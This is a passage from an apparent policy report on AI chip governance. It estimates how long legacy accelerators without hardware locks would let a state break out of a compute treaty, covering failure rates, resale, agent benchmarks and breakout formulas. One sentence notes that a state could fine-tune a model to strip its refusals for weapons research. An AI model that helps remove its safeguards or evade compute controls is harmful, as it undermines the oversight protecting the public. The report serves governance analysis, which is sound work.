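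If a data centre had no spare power, its owner could run a new chip only by switching off an old one. The swap would often be worthwhile. Based on power ratings in Epoch AI's data, an Ampere A100 draws about 1,270 watts per H100e and a Blackwell B200 about 475, so replacing A100s with B200s would give 2.7 times as much computing for the same electricity. A power limit would slow the growth of total capacity, but it would also lead owners to switch off the oldest chips first, so the legacy share of running capacity might fall quite quickly.

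The share of old chips that matters for breakout includes stored chips that still work, which a count of running chips would miss. A state preparing to break out could switch off its protected chips and use their electricity to run old ones, such as A100s kept in a warehouse. It would need suitable servers and some time to reinstall the chips.

Money and electricity also make the legacy share harder to dilute after a late mandate than the formula suggests. Bringing that share down to 10% without removing any old chips takes nine H100e of new protected capacity for every H100e of legacy capacity, however long that takes to build. That means about 480 million H100e of new chips for a mandate at the start of 2027, when the legacy stock is 53 million H100e, and 3.1 billion for a mandate in 2029, when the stock is 345 million.

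At late-2025 prices, one H100e of computing cost roughly $11,000, so the new chips would cost about $5 trillion in the first case and $35 trillion in the second. If chips kept improving by 40% a year, the second cost might fall to $6–7 trillion by 2031. Servers, buildings and power equipment would add a great deal to that.

The electricity looks even harder to find. In the 2029 case, the old and new chips together would total almost 3.5 billion H100e. If they all drew 410 watts per H100e, as Google's TPU v7 does, they would need about 1,400 gigawatts. If the chips became three times as efficient, about the improvement from the A100 to the TPU v7, they would still need more than 450 gigawatts before cooling and other overheads. All AI computing used tens of gigawatts in mid-2026.

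Supplying that much electricity within two and a half years of a 2029 mandate seems impossible unless AI itself greatly speeds up the rest of the economy. Epoch AI similarly argues that once the leading AI developers use most of the world's chips, they could keep growing fourfold a year only if total investment more than doubled annually, which would require a dramatic acceleration in economic growth. For a 2029 mandate, the flat-spending and 1.5-fold columns are probably better guides than the 2.5-fold one, and both reach the 10% mark in five to six years.

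### The estimate of 3.7 to 7.9 years

A treaty negotiator also has to count the time before the first chip with governance features leaves the factory. In *Part II* of the flexHEG reports, Petrie and Aarne (2025) estimate the total time from when a chip manufacturer starts serious work on these features until chips without them no longer matter at the frontier.

They first estimate that adding flexHEG hardware to all the leading accelerator designs might take one to four years. They call this estimate rough because Nvidia doesn't publish its engineering timelines. Some of their sources say a major change to chip architecture takes three years from design to rollout, so one year looks optimistic.

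The new chips then have to displace the old ones. Using Epoch AI's data on successive Nvidia generations, Petrie and Aarne estimate that an older generation stops being useful for frontier development 2.7 to 3.9 years after a new one is launched. Adding this to the range for the previous stage gives a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years.

The estimate assumes that manufacturers cooperate from the first day, since outsiders can't alter a proprietary chip. It also assumes that all the leading designers finish within the same four years and that every new chip has the feature from then on. Finally, it assumes that installed computing power keeps growing as it has in the past. Petrie and Aarne say that slower growth would lengthen the wait, and they doubt that the trend can be relied on after 2030, when AI could start to need a significant fraction of the world's electricity production.

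Under the dilution formula, the 2.3-fold annual growth in the Nvidia series reduces the legacy share to about 11% after 2.7 years and about 4% after 3.9 years. The next table shows how long the share would take to reach those levels at other growth rates. It assumes that old chips stop mattering at the frontier once their share is that low, however quickly it fell.

| Growth after the mandate date | Displacement | Total, with 1 to 4 years of design |
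|---|---|---|
| Total grows 2.3-fold a year | 2.7–3.9 years | 3.7–7.9 years |
| Total grows 2.5-fold a year | 2.5–3.5 years | 3.5–7.5 years |
| Total grows 1.5-fold a year | 5.5–8.0 years | 6.5–12.0 years |
| Flat spending | 4.8–7.6 years | 5.8–11.6 years |
| Flat production | 14–41 years | 15–45 years |

The latest sales figures thus barely change the original estimate. If design work began in January 2027 and the stock grew 2.5-fold a year, old chips would stop mattering at the frontier between mid-2030 and mid-2034. With 1.5-fold growth, this would happen between mid-2033 and the end of 2038. The design time and the growth rate contribute about equally to the uncertainty, as long as production keeps growing.

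A long design phase also gives the stock of chips without governance features more time to grow, which a total in years doesn't show. Even if the stock grew only 1.5-fold a year, it would be about five times its present size after four years of design work, compared with 1.5 times after one year.

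## How failure and retirement remove old chips

Data-centre GPUs rarely fail permanently. In the best recent field data, operators replaced less than 1% of them each year. At that rate, a legacy stock of 53 million H100e, the middle estimate for a mandate at the start of 2027, would still be about 50 million five years later. Companies retire chips much faster than chips fail, but most retired chips still work.

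Estimates of how long chips last differ widely, partly because people use "lifespan" for three different things. Physical failure means nobody can get the chip running again. Accounting life is the number of years over which a company spreads the chip's cost. Commercial retirement happens when an owner switches off a working chip because a newer one would earn more from the same power and floor space. Only physical failure lowers the survival rate, the s in the dilution formula.

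### Measured failure rates

*Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) examines Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. Its 448 A100s logged 14,821 critical errors over 895 days, but the staff replaced only four of them, which would no longer start. Its 608 H100s logged 1,821 errors over 146 days, and the staff replaced two that had memory faults. The annual replacement rates were therefore 0.4% for the A100s and 0.8% for the H100s. These rates are imprecise because so few chips were replaced, and the true H100 rate could be as high as 3%.

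A reset or a restart clears most errors. *Leto* (2026), a paper on recovering from failures during training, cites a study of 256 GPUs in which restarting the software resolved 73% of failures. Across 19 large training jobs at the Chinese company ByteDance, restarting on the same hardware resolved only 23%. The failures that the paper calls fatal include those that a hardware reset can fix, so a fatal failure does not always mean that the chip is permanently broken.

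Old chips can be reliable. For *DumpsterCluster* (2026), Cao, Guo and colleagues built a cluster from 128 second-hand V100s, a Volta chip released in 2018, and ran it for a year. They had to replace one GPU, five CPUs and two network cards. The paper's annual failure rate of 6.25% counts all eight parts; the rate for GPUs alone was 0.8%. The team had stress-tested the chips beforehand and rejected the weak ones, so an unsorted batch would probably fail more often.

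Much higher failure rates usually come from counting interruptions. The market-research firm TrendForce repeated an estimate that 9% of H100s fail each year and 27% within three years. That estimate is based on Meta's training of Llama 3, which GPU and memory faults interrupted 220 times in 54 days. It counts each interruption as a lost chip, so 9% is best read as an upper limit.

*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Meta training job with 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day. If each server held eight GPUs, that is about one interruption a year for every ten GPUs. Hardware caused 78% of the interruptions, but the hardware included network switches, cables and storage drives with faulty firmware.

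| System | Event counted | Events per 100 chips a year |
|---|---|---|
| Delta, 448 A100s, 895 days | Replacement of the chip | 0.4 |
| Delta, 608 H100s, 146 days | Replacement of the chip | 0.8 |
| Second-hand cluster, 128 V100s, one year | Replacement of the chip | 0.8 |
| Titan, 19,319 GPUs, up to seven years | Fault that often led to replacement | 4–6 |
| Llama 3 training, 16,384 H100s, 54 days | GPU or memory fault that stopped training | 9 |
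| Later Meta training, about 32,000 GPUs | Any unexpected interruption | about 10 |

The highest figure comes from IBM, which reported hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month in its AI clusters, according to *ReviveMoE* (2026). Many of these failures needed repair by the vendor. Repaired machines return to service, so the figure is a poor guide to permanent losses while vendors cooperate. A state under sanctions might be unable to get vendor repairs.

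Delta's data may understate how often chips fail. Its A100s were busy 51% of the time on average and its H100s 41%, whereas a company training large models would work its chips harder. The H100s were also in their first months of service, and their memory produced uncorrectable errors 3.2 times as often per chip as the A100s' memory.

GPU failures on Titan, an American supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019, show the risk of assuming that a low early failure rate will continue. Min, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data*, analysed 19,319 GPUs from Titan's older batch, of which 4,220 failed. Earlier work had traced the two main kinds of failure to bad resistors on the boards. One kind peaked at around three and a half years of service, and the other had its first peak at about the same age. By early 2017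 the operators had replaced roughly 8,500 GPUs, partly as a precaution, according to Zimmer, Maxwell and colleagues, in *GPU Age-Aware Scheduling to Improve the Reliability of Leadership Jobs on Titan*.

Cooling made a large difference to how long Titan's GPUs lasted. Goedecke's blog post *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* reports that more than 90% of the best-cooled third survived six years, compared with a little over 60% of those in the warmest positions. That works out to annual losses of under 2% for the coolest GPUs and about 8% for the warmest. A state that ran old chips in improvised buildings could expect to lose more of them.

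Epoch AI chose the five-year average chip life in its Nvidia estimate as a midpoint between the Titan supercomputer, where each GPU averaged 2.9 years between failures, and the Llama 3 training run, where each averaged about nine. It treats both figures as lower limits on how long chips last because the failures were not necessarily permanent. Assuming three years instead of five lowers its total for the end of 2024 from about 4 × 10²¹ operations per second to 3 × 10²¹, while assuming nine leaves it at about 4 × 10²¹.

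### Three years or six

An unnamed Google architect expected data-centre GPUs under heavy use to last one to three years. Tom's Hardware's *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short* found this plausible because modern chips give off 700 watts or more, which physically stresses the silicon. Neither the architect nor the article offered failure data beyond the Llama 3 interruptions.

Other three-year figures describe commercial practice. Cao and colleagues put the usual time from shipment to decommissioning at about three years, in line with warranty periods. The newsletter ChinaTalk used three years in a cost model, but added that the hardware may last much longer and that three years may just be when upgrading pays. *GPU Useful Life*, an unsigned compilation of industry evidence, quotes that remark.

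Several large fleets have stayed in service for longer. Summit, the successor to Titan, ran more than 27,000 V100s from 2018 to 2024, and Goedecke found no sign that its operators had needed to buy a second set. *Analysis of the carbon footprint of HPC* (2025) puts the typical life of a supercomputer at five to seven years. In late 2025, Google still had seven- and eight-year-old TPUs in full use, according to a note from the research firm Alpine Macro that Ma reported.

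Company accounts are limited evidence of how long AI chips last, because the lifespan they use is the company's own assumption. If a company buys a chip for $30,000 and assumes it will last six years, it records a cost of $5,000 a year. If it assumes three years, it records $10,000 a year and a lower profit, but the chip runs exactly the same. *GPU Useful Life* reports that Amazon shortened its assumed life from six years to five in January 2025, citing the faster development of AI hardware. Meta assumes 5.5 years, and Google and Microsoft assume six.

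The investor Michael Burry argues that large technology companies depreciate their chips over too many years and will understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Alpine Macro replied that demand for inference keeps old chips useful and that better software has made the A100 two to three times as fast as it was at launch. They disagree about how soon chips stop earning money. If Burry is right, more working chips will reach the second-hand market early, which would be worse for a treaty.

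Resale prices give some support to the view that chips last longer. Cao and colleagues found that an A100 with 40 GB of memory sold for $1,900 in March 2026, nearly six years after release. That was 16% of its launch price, while the curve they fitted to V100 prices implies about 8.5% of launch price at the same age. Buyers would be unlikely to pay $1,900 for a chip they expected to fail within months.

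The evidence suggests that between 90% and 99% of legacy capacity survives each year, with 95% a reasonable middle value. The 95% figure is well below the survival rate recorded for Delta, to allow for harder use and for wear in later years. A rate of 75%, at which half the chips would be gone in 2.4 years, is useful for testing what happens if the Google architect was right or if commercial retirement puts chips beyond use.

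### The effect on the stock

The table applies three survival rates to the 53 million H100e of a 2027 mandate.

| Survival rate | Left after 3 years | Left after 5 years | Time for half to go |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 45 million H100e (86%) | 41 million (77%) | 13.5 years |
| 0.90 | 39 million (73%) | 31 million (59%) | 6.6 years |
| 0.75 | 22 million (42%) | 13 million (24%) | 2.4 years |

Even the highest loss rate leaves a large stock if the mandate comes late. On the middle growth path, China would hold about 34 million H100e of legacy chips at the start of 2029. If it lost a quarter of them every year, it would still have 8 million in 2034, four times what it probably had at the end of 2025.

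A constant survival rate may be wrong, because chips of the same age might wear out at around the same time. Epoch AI's bell curve of lifespans, applied to a stock as young as the legacy stock would be, leaves roughly 70% of the chips after three years, 30% after five and less than 1% after eight. A constant annual survival rate of 0.9 would leave 43% after eight years. If the bell curve is right, the old chips will largely be gone within a decade. Google's surviving old TPUs are evidence against it, but they don't show how many others failed or were retired, and nobody has yet followed a large fleet of H100s to the end of its life.

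Chip survival affects the legacy share much less than growth in total capacity does, at least while production grows quickly. If total capacity grows 2.5-fold a year and no chips fail, the dilution formula puts the share at 10% after 2.5 years. An annual survival rate of 0.95 brings that date forward by about seven weeks, and a rate of 0.75 brings it forward by about seven months. If total capacity grew only 1.5-fold a year, the same survival rates would bring the 10% date forward by eight months and more than two years, respectively.

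Epoch AI expects retirements to have little effect on its cumulative total because most of the chips sold are recent. Of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, about 13 million were less than a year old. If a tenth of the older 7 million had failed during the year, the total would have been only 3.5% lower. This reasoning depends on new sales replenishing the total. After a mandate, nobody makes more legacy chips, so every failure permanently shrinks the legacy stock, even if the loss is small compared with the number of protected chips added that year.

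### Where retired chips go

Commercial owners retire old chips largely because they use too much electricity. When Cao and colleagues ran a language model with 70 billion parameters, their V100s used about 30 times as much electricity per token (a word or part of a word) as H100s. A cloud company paying that bill for years would lose to its competitors, but a state that needed the chips for a few months might accept it.

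The purchase price would not be an obstacle. A V100 cost $10,000 at launch and $60 in bulk by March 2026. Epoch AI's figures imply that there were about 880,000 V100s at the Volta generation's peak. Together they would match about 110,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic, which is about as much raw computing power as the imaginary state's legacy stock in the first example. At $60 each they would cost a little over $50 million, though trying to buy them all would drive the price up, and many have probably been scrapped.

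Far more capable chips will later reach the second-hand market. If owners resold their chips after three years, every chip first sold by the end of 2025 would have reached that market by the end of 2028. That is about 20 million H100e before subtracting failed chips, or ten times China's estimated stock at the end of 2025. Many owners will keep their chips for longer, so the chips should arrive more slowly than this. Alpine Macro expects Chinese demand for AI chips to remain "insatiable" and the black market to keep meeting part of it.

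Resale also makes chips harder to find. The five American companies that own most of the world's capacity keep it mostly in large data centres that inspectors could locate, but a broker may split one retired cluster among dozens of buyers. Epoch AI finds it harder to track clusters that go offline than new ones that start up. An inspector who relied on owners' declarations could see the declared legacy stock shrink while the chips moved to undeclared sites. Unless someone has verified that a retired chip was destroyed, it is safer to count it as available.

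Storage probably slows ageing as well, since a stored chip does no work and, according to Tom's Hardware, lighter use prolongs a GPU's life. A state planning a quick breakout would store whole servers to avoid reinstalling loose chips.

Such a state would also want spares, because it could not order new legacy chips. Titan's operators had this problem when Nvidia stopped making their GPU, and they had to save the replacements for the positions most at risk. At an annual survival rate of 0.95, a state that wanted 100,000 working H100e after five years would have to start with 129,000. At 0.9 it would need 169,000, and at 0.75 about 421,000. At the second-hand price of $18,500 that Cao and colleagues give for an H100, the 29,000 extra chips in the first case would cost around $540 million. Seven of the eight failed parts in their cluster were ordinary processors and network cards, which would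 remain on open sale.

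## How much frontier work older chips can still do

The H100e rating overstates how many AI agents old chips can run. For each H100e, Hopper chips probably do between a seventh and a half as much agent work as newer chips. They compare better with newer chips at training models and running experiments.

### Memory, links, number formats and energy

A chip runs a model in two stages. During prefill, it processes the whole input at once. During decoding, it produces the answer one token at a time. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates the length of each stage as

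time = max(computing time, data-moving time),

because a chip can calculate and fetch data simultaneously. In prefill, the chip applies each of the model's weights (its learned numbers) to thousands of tokens, so arithmetic speed sets the pace. In decoding, it has to read the weights again for every step, so memory bandwidth usually sets the pace. Training is more like prefill, since the chip works through long stretches of text at once.

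The table compares four generations of Nvidia chips. The H100 and GB300 figures come from *Chip Specifications*, a data sheet from the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, and the A100 and Rubin figures come from Nvidia's published specifications. The GB300 is the Blackwell B300 chip in a rack of 72.

| | A100 | H100 | GB300 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 2020 | 2022 | 2025 | 2026 |
| Memory | 80 GB | 80 GB | 278 GB | 288 GB |
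| Memory bandwidth | 2.0 TB/s | 3.35 TB/s | 8 TB/s | 22 TB/s |
| 8-bit operations per second | 624 trillion (integers only) | 1,979 trillion | 5,000 trillion | about 17,500 trillion |
| 4-bit floating-point operations per second | none | none | 15,000 trillion | 35,000 trillion or more |
| Link speed to nearby chips, each way | 300 GB/s | 450 GB/s | 900 GB/s | 1,800 GB/s |
| Chips joined by these links | 8 | 8 | 72 | 72 |
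| H100e rating | 0.3 | 1 | 2.5 | about 9 |

Older chips have plenty of memory for their rated compute, but that memory is split into small pools. A fleet of A100s rated at one million H100e would contain about 3.2 million chips, with three times the total memory of a million H100s and almost twice the memory bandwidth. However, the eight H100s in a server share only 0.64 TB over fast links, while a GB300 rack shares 20 TB.

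Each group of chips needs its own copy of the model, and only the remaining memory can hold users' conversations. Epoch AI gives the example of Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with a trillion parameters that takes up 500 GB in 4-bit form. Epoch puts the KV cache for a conversation of 128,000 tokens at about 4.5 GB. This cache stores intermediate results so that the chip doesn't have to process the whole conversation again at each step.

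| Group of chips | Memory left after loading the model | Long conversations per chip | Long conversations per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 H100s | 0.14 TB | 4 | 4 |
| 8 H200s | 0.63 TB | 18 | 18 |
| 72 GB300s | 19.5 TB | 60 | 24 |

These are upper limits, because the chips also need some working memory. The H200 has the same H100e rating as the H100 but room for more than four times as many conversations. Larger models widen the gap. Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, would take up 1.4 TB in 4-bit form, so it would need at least three H100 servers just to hold the model. Data would then have to travel between servers at 50 GB/s per chip, a ninth of the speed inside a server.

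Training also depends on the links between chips, because the chips have to exchange results constantly. Slow links can leave chips idle, but engineers have had years to arrange the work around the limits of eight-chip servers. A trillion-parameter model in training needs perhaps 16 TB of memory for its weights and related data. A few hundred H100s can hold that, so a cluster of many thousands has ample room.

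The number formats a chip supports affect how fast it can train and run models. An A100 can't do 8-bit floating-point arithmetic, which developers use to speed up training, so it has to train in 16-bit. The resulting disadvantage is smaller than the peak speeds imply. In SemiAnalysis' *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (2025), H100s training a model the size of GPT-3 reached 54% of their peak speed in 16-bit but only about 40% in 8-bit. If A100s also reached 54%, each would do about 0.22 times the work of an H100 training in 8-bit, compared with its rating of 0.32.

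The difference is greater for 4-bit arithmetic, which developers use mainly to run finished models. A GB300 does 7.6 times as many 4-bit operations per second as an H100 does 8-bit operations. An H100 can store a model's weights in 4 bits to save memory, but it must convert them to a larger format before calculating with them.

Energy per operation limits what an owner can afford to run and how many chips a site can power, but not what a chip can compute. An H100 draws 700 watts, and A100s draw almost twice that per H100e. SemiAnalysis's profile of the GB300 lists its power rating as 1,400 watts, or about 550 per H100e. That is more than the B200's 475 because the GB300's improvements are in memory and 4-bit arithmetic, which aren't counted in H100e.

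### Tests with AI agents

Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index compares chips by their memory and the communication between them, which the H100e leaves out, as well as by their arithmetic speed (Li 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*). Combining the index with chip sales gave the growth rates reported earlier, 4.6-fold in a year for agentic inference capacity and 2.6-fold for 8-bit computing.

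The two rates imply that older chips provide less agentic inference per H100e than new ones. If the stock starts the year with one unit of computing and one unit of agentic inference, new chips add 1.6 units of computing and 3.6 units of inference by the end of the year. The new chips therefore provide about 2.3 times as much inference per H100e as the stock they joined. That stock already included some Blackwell chips, so the gap between the new chips and Hopper alone is probably larger.

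Epoch AI's earlier model gave a different result. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that computing capacity was growing 3.4-fold a year and memory bandwidth 4.1-fold. It projected that the capacity to run a fixed model would also grow 3.4-fold a year, with little difference between short and long inputs. On that estimate, old chips would fall behind no faster in running models than in raw computing. The model assumed that all the chips were in 72-chip Blackwell racks, so it left out the disadvantage of smaller groups.

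Two new benchmarks measure agent work directly. In *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026), the independent testing company Artificial Analysis replayed sessions in which coding agents had fixed problems in public software. The sessions lasted up to 200 turns, and the average request had about 27,000 input tokens. The test adds simultaneous agents until the system becomes too slow. At the easiest setting, each agent must receive at least 20 tokens per second, and the answer must usually begin within ten seconds.

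*AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) describes SemiAnalysis's benchmark, which uses 393 recorded sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. The recordings keep the length and timing of each request and the bursts of work by sub-agents, but leave out the users' text. Requests are much longer than in AgentPerf, with a median input of 88,000 tokens in tests with DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model with about 1.6 trillion parameters.

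The next table gives the newer chip's advantage in these tests and in a more general comparison, SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs H200*.

| Test and measure | Chips | Advantage of the newer chip | Who made the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentPerf, agents per megawatt | GB300 and H200 | up to 20 times | Nvidia, from independent test runs |
| AgentX with DeepSeek V4 Pro, output per megawatt | GB300 and Hopper | up to 15 times | Nvidia |
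| AgentX with Qwen3.5, performance per dollar | B300 and H100 | 12 times | independent testers |
| General inference, tokens per chip | GB300 and H200 | 12 to 19 times | independent testers |

The 20-fold figure is Nvidia's interpretation of the AgentPerf results and probably overstates the gap. Nvidia tuned the GB300 system itself, while Artificial Analysis set up the H200 system without the vendor's help and warns that the H200 system may have more room to improve. The power measurement also covers only the chips and their memory, not cooling or networking. IT Brief New Zealand, a trade news site, reported the 15-fold figure, which also comes from Nvidia.

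The independent figures also depend heavily on the conditions. In *InferenceX v2*, Patel, Quilici and Shan (2026) found that the GB300 had an advantage of up to 65 times over a well-configured H100 system, and up to 100 times when the GB300 used 4-bit arithmetic. In AgentX, however, H200s serving DeepSeek V4 to a few users at a time were competitive with B200s per dollar. The H200s fell behind as the load grew because they ran out of fast memory. Moving conversations to the server's ordinary memory made room for more users but caused unreasonable delays.

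Software explains part of the gap. Quilici and colleagues found that Hopper chips struggled with Kimi K3 partly because the model is so large, and partly because Nvidia and the developers of vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, had not focused on tuning for Hopper. A state with good engineers could do some of that tuning itself. SemiAnalysis found that, during 2024, better software alone made H100s 57% faster at training.

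The GB300 is rated at 2.5 H100e, so its 12- to 19-fold advantage per chip means it does roughly five to seven times as much work per H100e. Together with the growth rates from Epoch AI's index, this suggests discounting Hopper chips by a factor of two to seven when they run large models for many agents. A million H100s would then match 140,000 to 500,000 H100e of newer chips. For a smaller model or a light load, the discount could almost disappear.

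Early samples of Rubin, Blackwell's successor, delivered 5.4 times the performance per megawatt of a GB200, the slightly older Blackwell rack, when running the model DeepSeek R1, according to Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026) in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?*. In *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*, Koparkar (2026) gives Nvidia's much higher figure of up to 30 times the performance per watt of the GB300 for agent work, but SemiAnalysis had yet to review that result when Nvidia announced it in August.

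Under a mandate in 2029, most of the legacy stock would be Blackwell and Rubin chips. Many come in groups of 72, so they would lack the H100's main weakness. Applying today's Hopper discount to them would probably underestimate what they could do.

### Costs that a state could accept

The extra cost of running old chips would matter little to a state that needed them for only a few months. In SemiAnalysis's general comparison, producing a million tokens at the slowest of three speeds cost 75 cents on an H200 and 12 cents on a GB300. At those rates, ten trillion tokens would cost $7.5 million on the older chips and $1.2 million on the newer ones, a difference of about $6 million.

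Electricity wouldn't be an obstacle either. A million H100s at 700 watts each draw 0.7 gigawatts, and doubling that for servers, cooling and other equipment gives 1.4 gigawatts. Running them for six months would take about 6 terawatt-hours, which would cost roughly $500 million at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. By comparison, buying new chips with the same computing power would cost about $11 billion at late-2025 prices.

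Data centres of this size already exist. The Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, Indiana, has about 700,000 H100e and 1.1 gigawatts of power capacity, according to Epoch AI. That is almost 1.6 gigawatts per million H100e, slightly more than the estimate for H100s. A fleet of A100s with the same rating would need about 2.5 gigawatts, which is harder to find in one place. Hopper chips, at least, still power some of the largest AI data centres in the United States, according to IFP, an American think tank.

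A state could also tolerate delays that would drive away paying customers. If its AI agents worked overnight on chip designs or cyberattacks, nobody would mind waiting a minute for the first word. In SemiAnalysis's comparison, the GB300's advantage over the H200 was smallest at the slowest speed, but it was still almost 12-fold.

A state in breakout can't fully make up for this lower output by spending more, because the supply of legacy chips is fixed. A company that needs more capacity can buy newer chips, but the state can only buy some more old ones second-hand. If each old chip runs a tenth as many agents as a new one, the state needs ten times as many chips to run the same number. It can pay any electricity bill, but if it can't get enough chips, it has to use fewer agents or smaller models. The agent benchmarks are therefore useful for estimating how much work a state would get from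 its old chips, but not very useful for predicting whether it would use them.

### Training, experiments and running models

If the frontier keeps advancing, training a frontier model is the first capability that older chips lose. Epoch AI finds that the computing used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a fixed fleet that can supply ten times the computing needed for a frontier training run today could supply only 40% of what a frontier run would need in two years.

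In August 2025, about three years after the H100's release, SemiAnalysis still considered it the only practical Nvidia chip for the largest training runs, because the new GB200 racks were unreliable and their software was immature. A million H100s could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's, the largest that Epoch AI lists, in one to two weeks if they kept the efficiency that SemiAnalysis measured.

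The main problem is scale. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. It expected SpaceX's Colossus 2 to reach the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s in July 2026, and Meta's Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million at the start of 2028. A million H100s in one place would nearly match the capacity of the largest site in 2026, but would have only about a quarter of the capacity of the largest planned for 2028.

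Older chips become less useful for running models gradually, with no date after which they are useless. Eight H100s that can hold Kimi K2.6 in memory today will still be able to run it in 2032 if they still work. They will run it for far fewer agents than newer chips would, and future models may be too large for one server. A state that already had the weights of a forbidden model could start running it at once.

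Adapting an existing model is easier still, because fine-tuning (further training on a small amount of data) usually takes a tiny fraction of the computing used in the original run. A state could fine-tune a model to remove its refusals or specialise it in weapons research. A few servers might be enough, so a state could do this even after losing most of its older chips.

Old chips stay useful for research experiments almost as long. Researchers test new ideas on small models before they risk a large run. An A100 takes longer than a newer chip to run such a test, but the results are much the same. However, a method that works on a small model sometimes fails on a large one, so researchers also need some experiments closer to full size. Those have the same problems of scale as a frontier run, although less severe.

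Reinforcement learning has blurred the line between training and running a model. The model makes many attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and the developer trains the model on the results. Making the attempts is inference, which old chips do poorly when the model is large and the tasks are long. But the attempts can run almost independently of each other, so a state could generate them on old chips at many sites and send the results to its best cluster for training.

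### Training across scattered sites

A single training run is hard to spread across several sites because the chips must all keep the same version of the model. In ordinary training, each group of chips processes different text and calculates how the weights should change. The groups then combine their changes before the next step.

For a model with a trillion parameters, the changes to its parameters take up about 2 TB, or 16 trillion bits. Sending them between two sites over a link of one terabit per second takes 16 seconds. If each training step needs 20 seconds of computing, exchanging changes after every step makes the run 80% longer, unless the engineers can overlap the exchange with the computing. Exchanging changes only once every 500 steps makes the run less than 0.2% longer.

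Groups of chips can train a model together while exchanging updates only rarely, at least on a small scale. In *DiLoCo* (2023), Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained language models on eight groups of chips that communicated 500 times less than usual, and the results were as good as with ordinary training. The largest model had only 400 million parameters, though, and the method may become less efficient with many more groups.

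The company Prime Intellect later used a version of the method to train INTELLECT-1 (2024), a model with 10 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens. The training run used up to 14 servers at a time, spread over three continents and connected through the ordinary internet, and took roughly 6 × 10²² operations. Grok 4 took about 8,000 times as many, so INTELLECT-1 is weak evidence that a state could train a frontier model this way.

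Large companies with their own fibre are a better guide to what a state could do. Google reported in 2023 that it had trained Gemini Ultra, then its largest model, synchronously across several data centres. Microsoft has built a dedicated network between its Fairwater sites in Atlanta and Wisconsin so that they can work on the same training job. Epoch AI puts the two sites at about 740,000 and 450,000 H100e for mid-2026. Their combined total exceeds its projection for Colossus 2.

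A government that controls its national network could probably link a handful of large sites with modest losses. It would also need less power in any one place. If it split a million H100s across ten sites, each site would draw about 140 megawatts. China might need more sites. Alibaba's data centre at Zhangbei had about 130,000 H100e in January 2026, according to Epoch AI, so holding China's estimated stock of 2 million would take about 15 sites of that size.

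Mixed hardware makes training across sites harder. If one site has A100s and another has GB300s, the faster site must wait for the slower one unless engineers give it a larger share of the training data. Engineers must also make different number formats and software work together. Combining Huawei and Nvidia chips in one run would be harder still, because they need different low-level software. A state could avoid much of this by training only on its most uniform clusters.

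Second-hand chips that a state had spread over dozens of small buildings would add the least to a large training run. Each building would need a fast fibre connection and staff to deal with failures, and the extra computing power might not justify the effort.

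## How the old stock changes breakout time year by year

A state that held 2 million H100e of legacy chips on the mandate date could, on paper, repeat the largest training run with a published estimate in about a week. If frontier runs keep growing fivefold a year, a frontier-sized run two years later would take the same chips seven months. By then, the locks on newer chips would largely determine how fast the state could break out.

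### The breakout formulas

Let C be the number of operations that the forbidden result takes, and rL the number of useful operations per second that the legacy fleet delivers. With legacy chips alone,

breakout time = C/rL.

Protected chips can't do forbidden work until the state defeats their locks, which takes the defeat time, D. After that, they add a rate rP. If the old chips can finish the work alone within that time (C/rL ≤ D), rP makes no difference.

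If C/rL is longer than D, the old chips have done rL × D operations by the time the locks fail. The two fleets then share the remaining C − rL × D operations:

breakout time = D + (C − rL × D)/(rL + rP) = (C + rP × D)/(rL + rP).

When C/rL equals D, both formulas give D, so breakout time doesn't jump as one takes over from the other.

If the old chips alone can finish before the state defeats the governance feature (C/rL is shorter than D), making the feature harder to defeat doesn't lengthen breakout time. For example, if the old chips need 39 days, a lock that holds for 180 days and one that holds for ten years give the same breakout time. If C/rL is longer than D, each extra day of defeat time delays breakout by rP/(rL + rP) of a day, which is 0.9 days when protected chips make up 90% of the fleet.

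The second formula assumes that all the locks fail at once, that old and new chips can share the work without loss, and that the state starts trying to break the locks on the first day of the breakout. Secret preparation would shorten D.

### Choosing the inputs

The illustration starts with 2 million H100e, roughly China's estimated stock at the end of 2025. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) gives a lower figure of 1.12 million, based on data about chip owners. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used slightly less than 2 million at the time. A single site should hold 1.8 million by early 2027, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* profile.

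An H100 peaks at about 10¹⁵ operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. The illustration assumes training uses 40% of that peak. SemiAnalysis measured 54% on H100s, but a state that combined clusters of different ages would probably do worse. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes 15–35% for the H800, which has slower links than the H100. At 15%, every legacy-only time below would be 2.7 times as long. Training in 8-bit at 40% of the higher 8-bit peak would halve the times.

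Reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently; Denain and Wu assume 5–20% utilisation. If half of a run's operations were reinforcement learning at 10% utilisation, the run would take 2.5 times as long as one at 40% throughout.

The illustration starts C at 5 × 10²⁶ operations, Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, the largest training run Epoch lists. C then grows fivefold a year, in line with the past trend, which has a 90% interval of four- to sixfold.

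The final training run is only part of the work. Denain and Wu found that final runs took 9.6% of all spending on computing for research and development at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. Z.ai and MiniMax are Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they went public.

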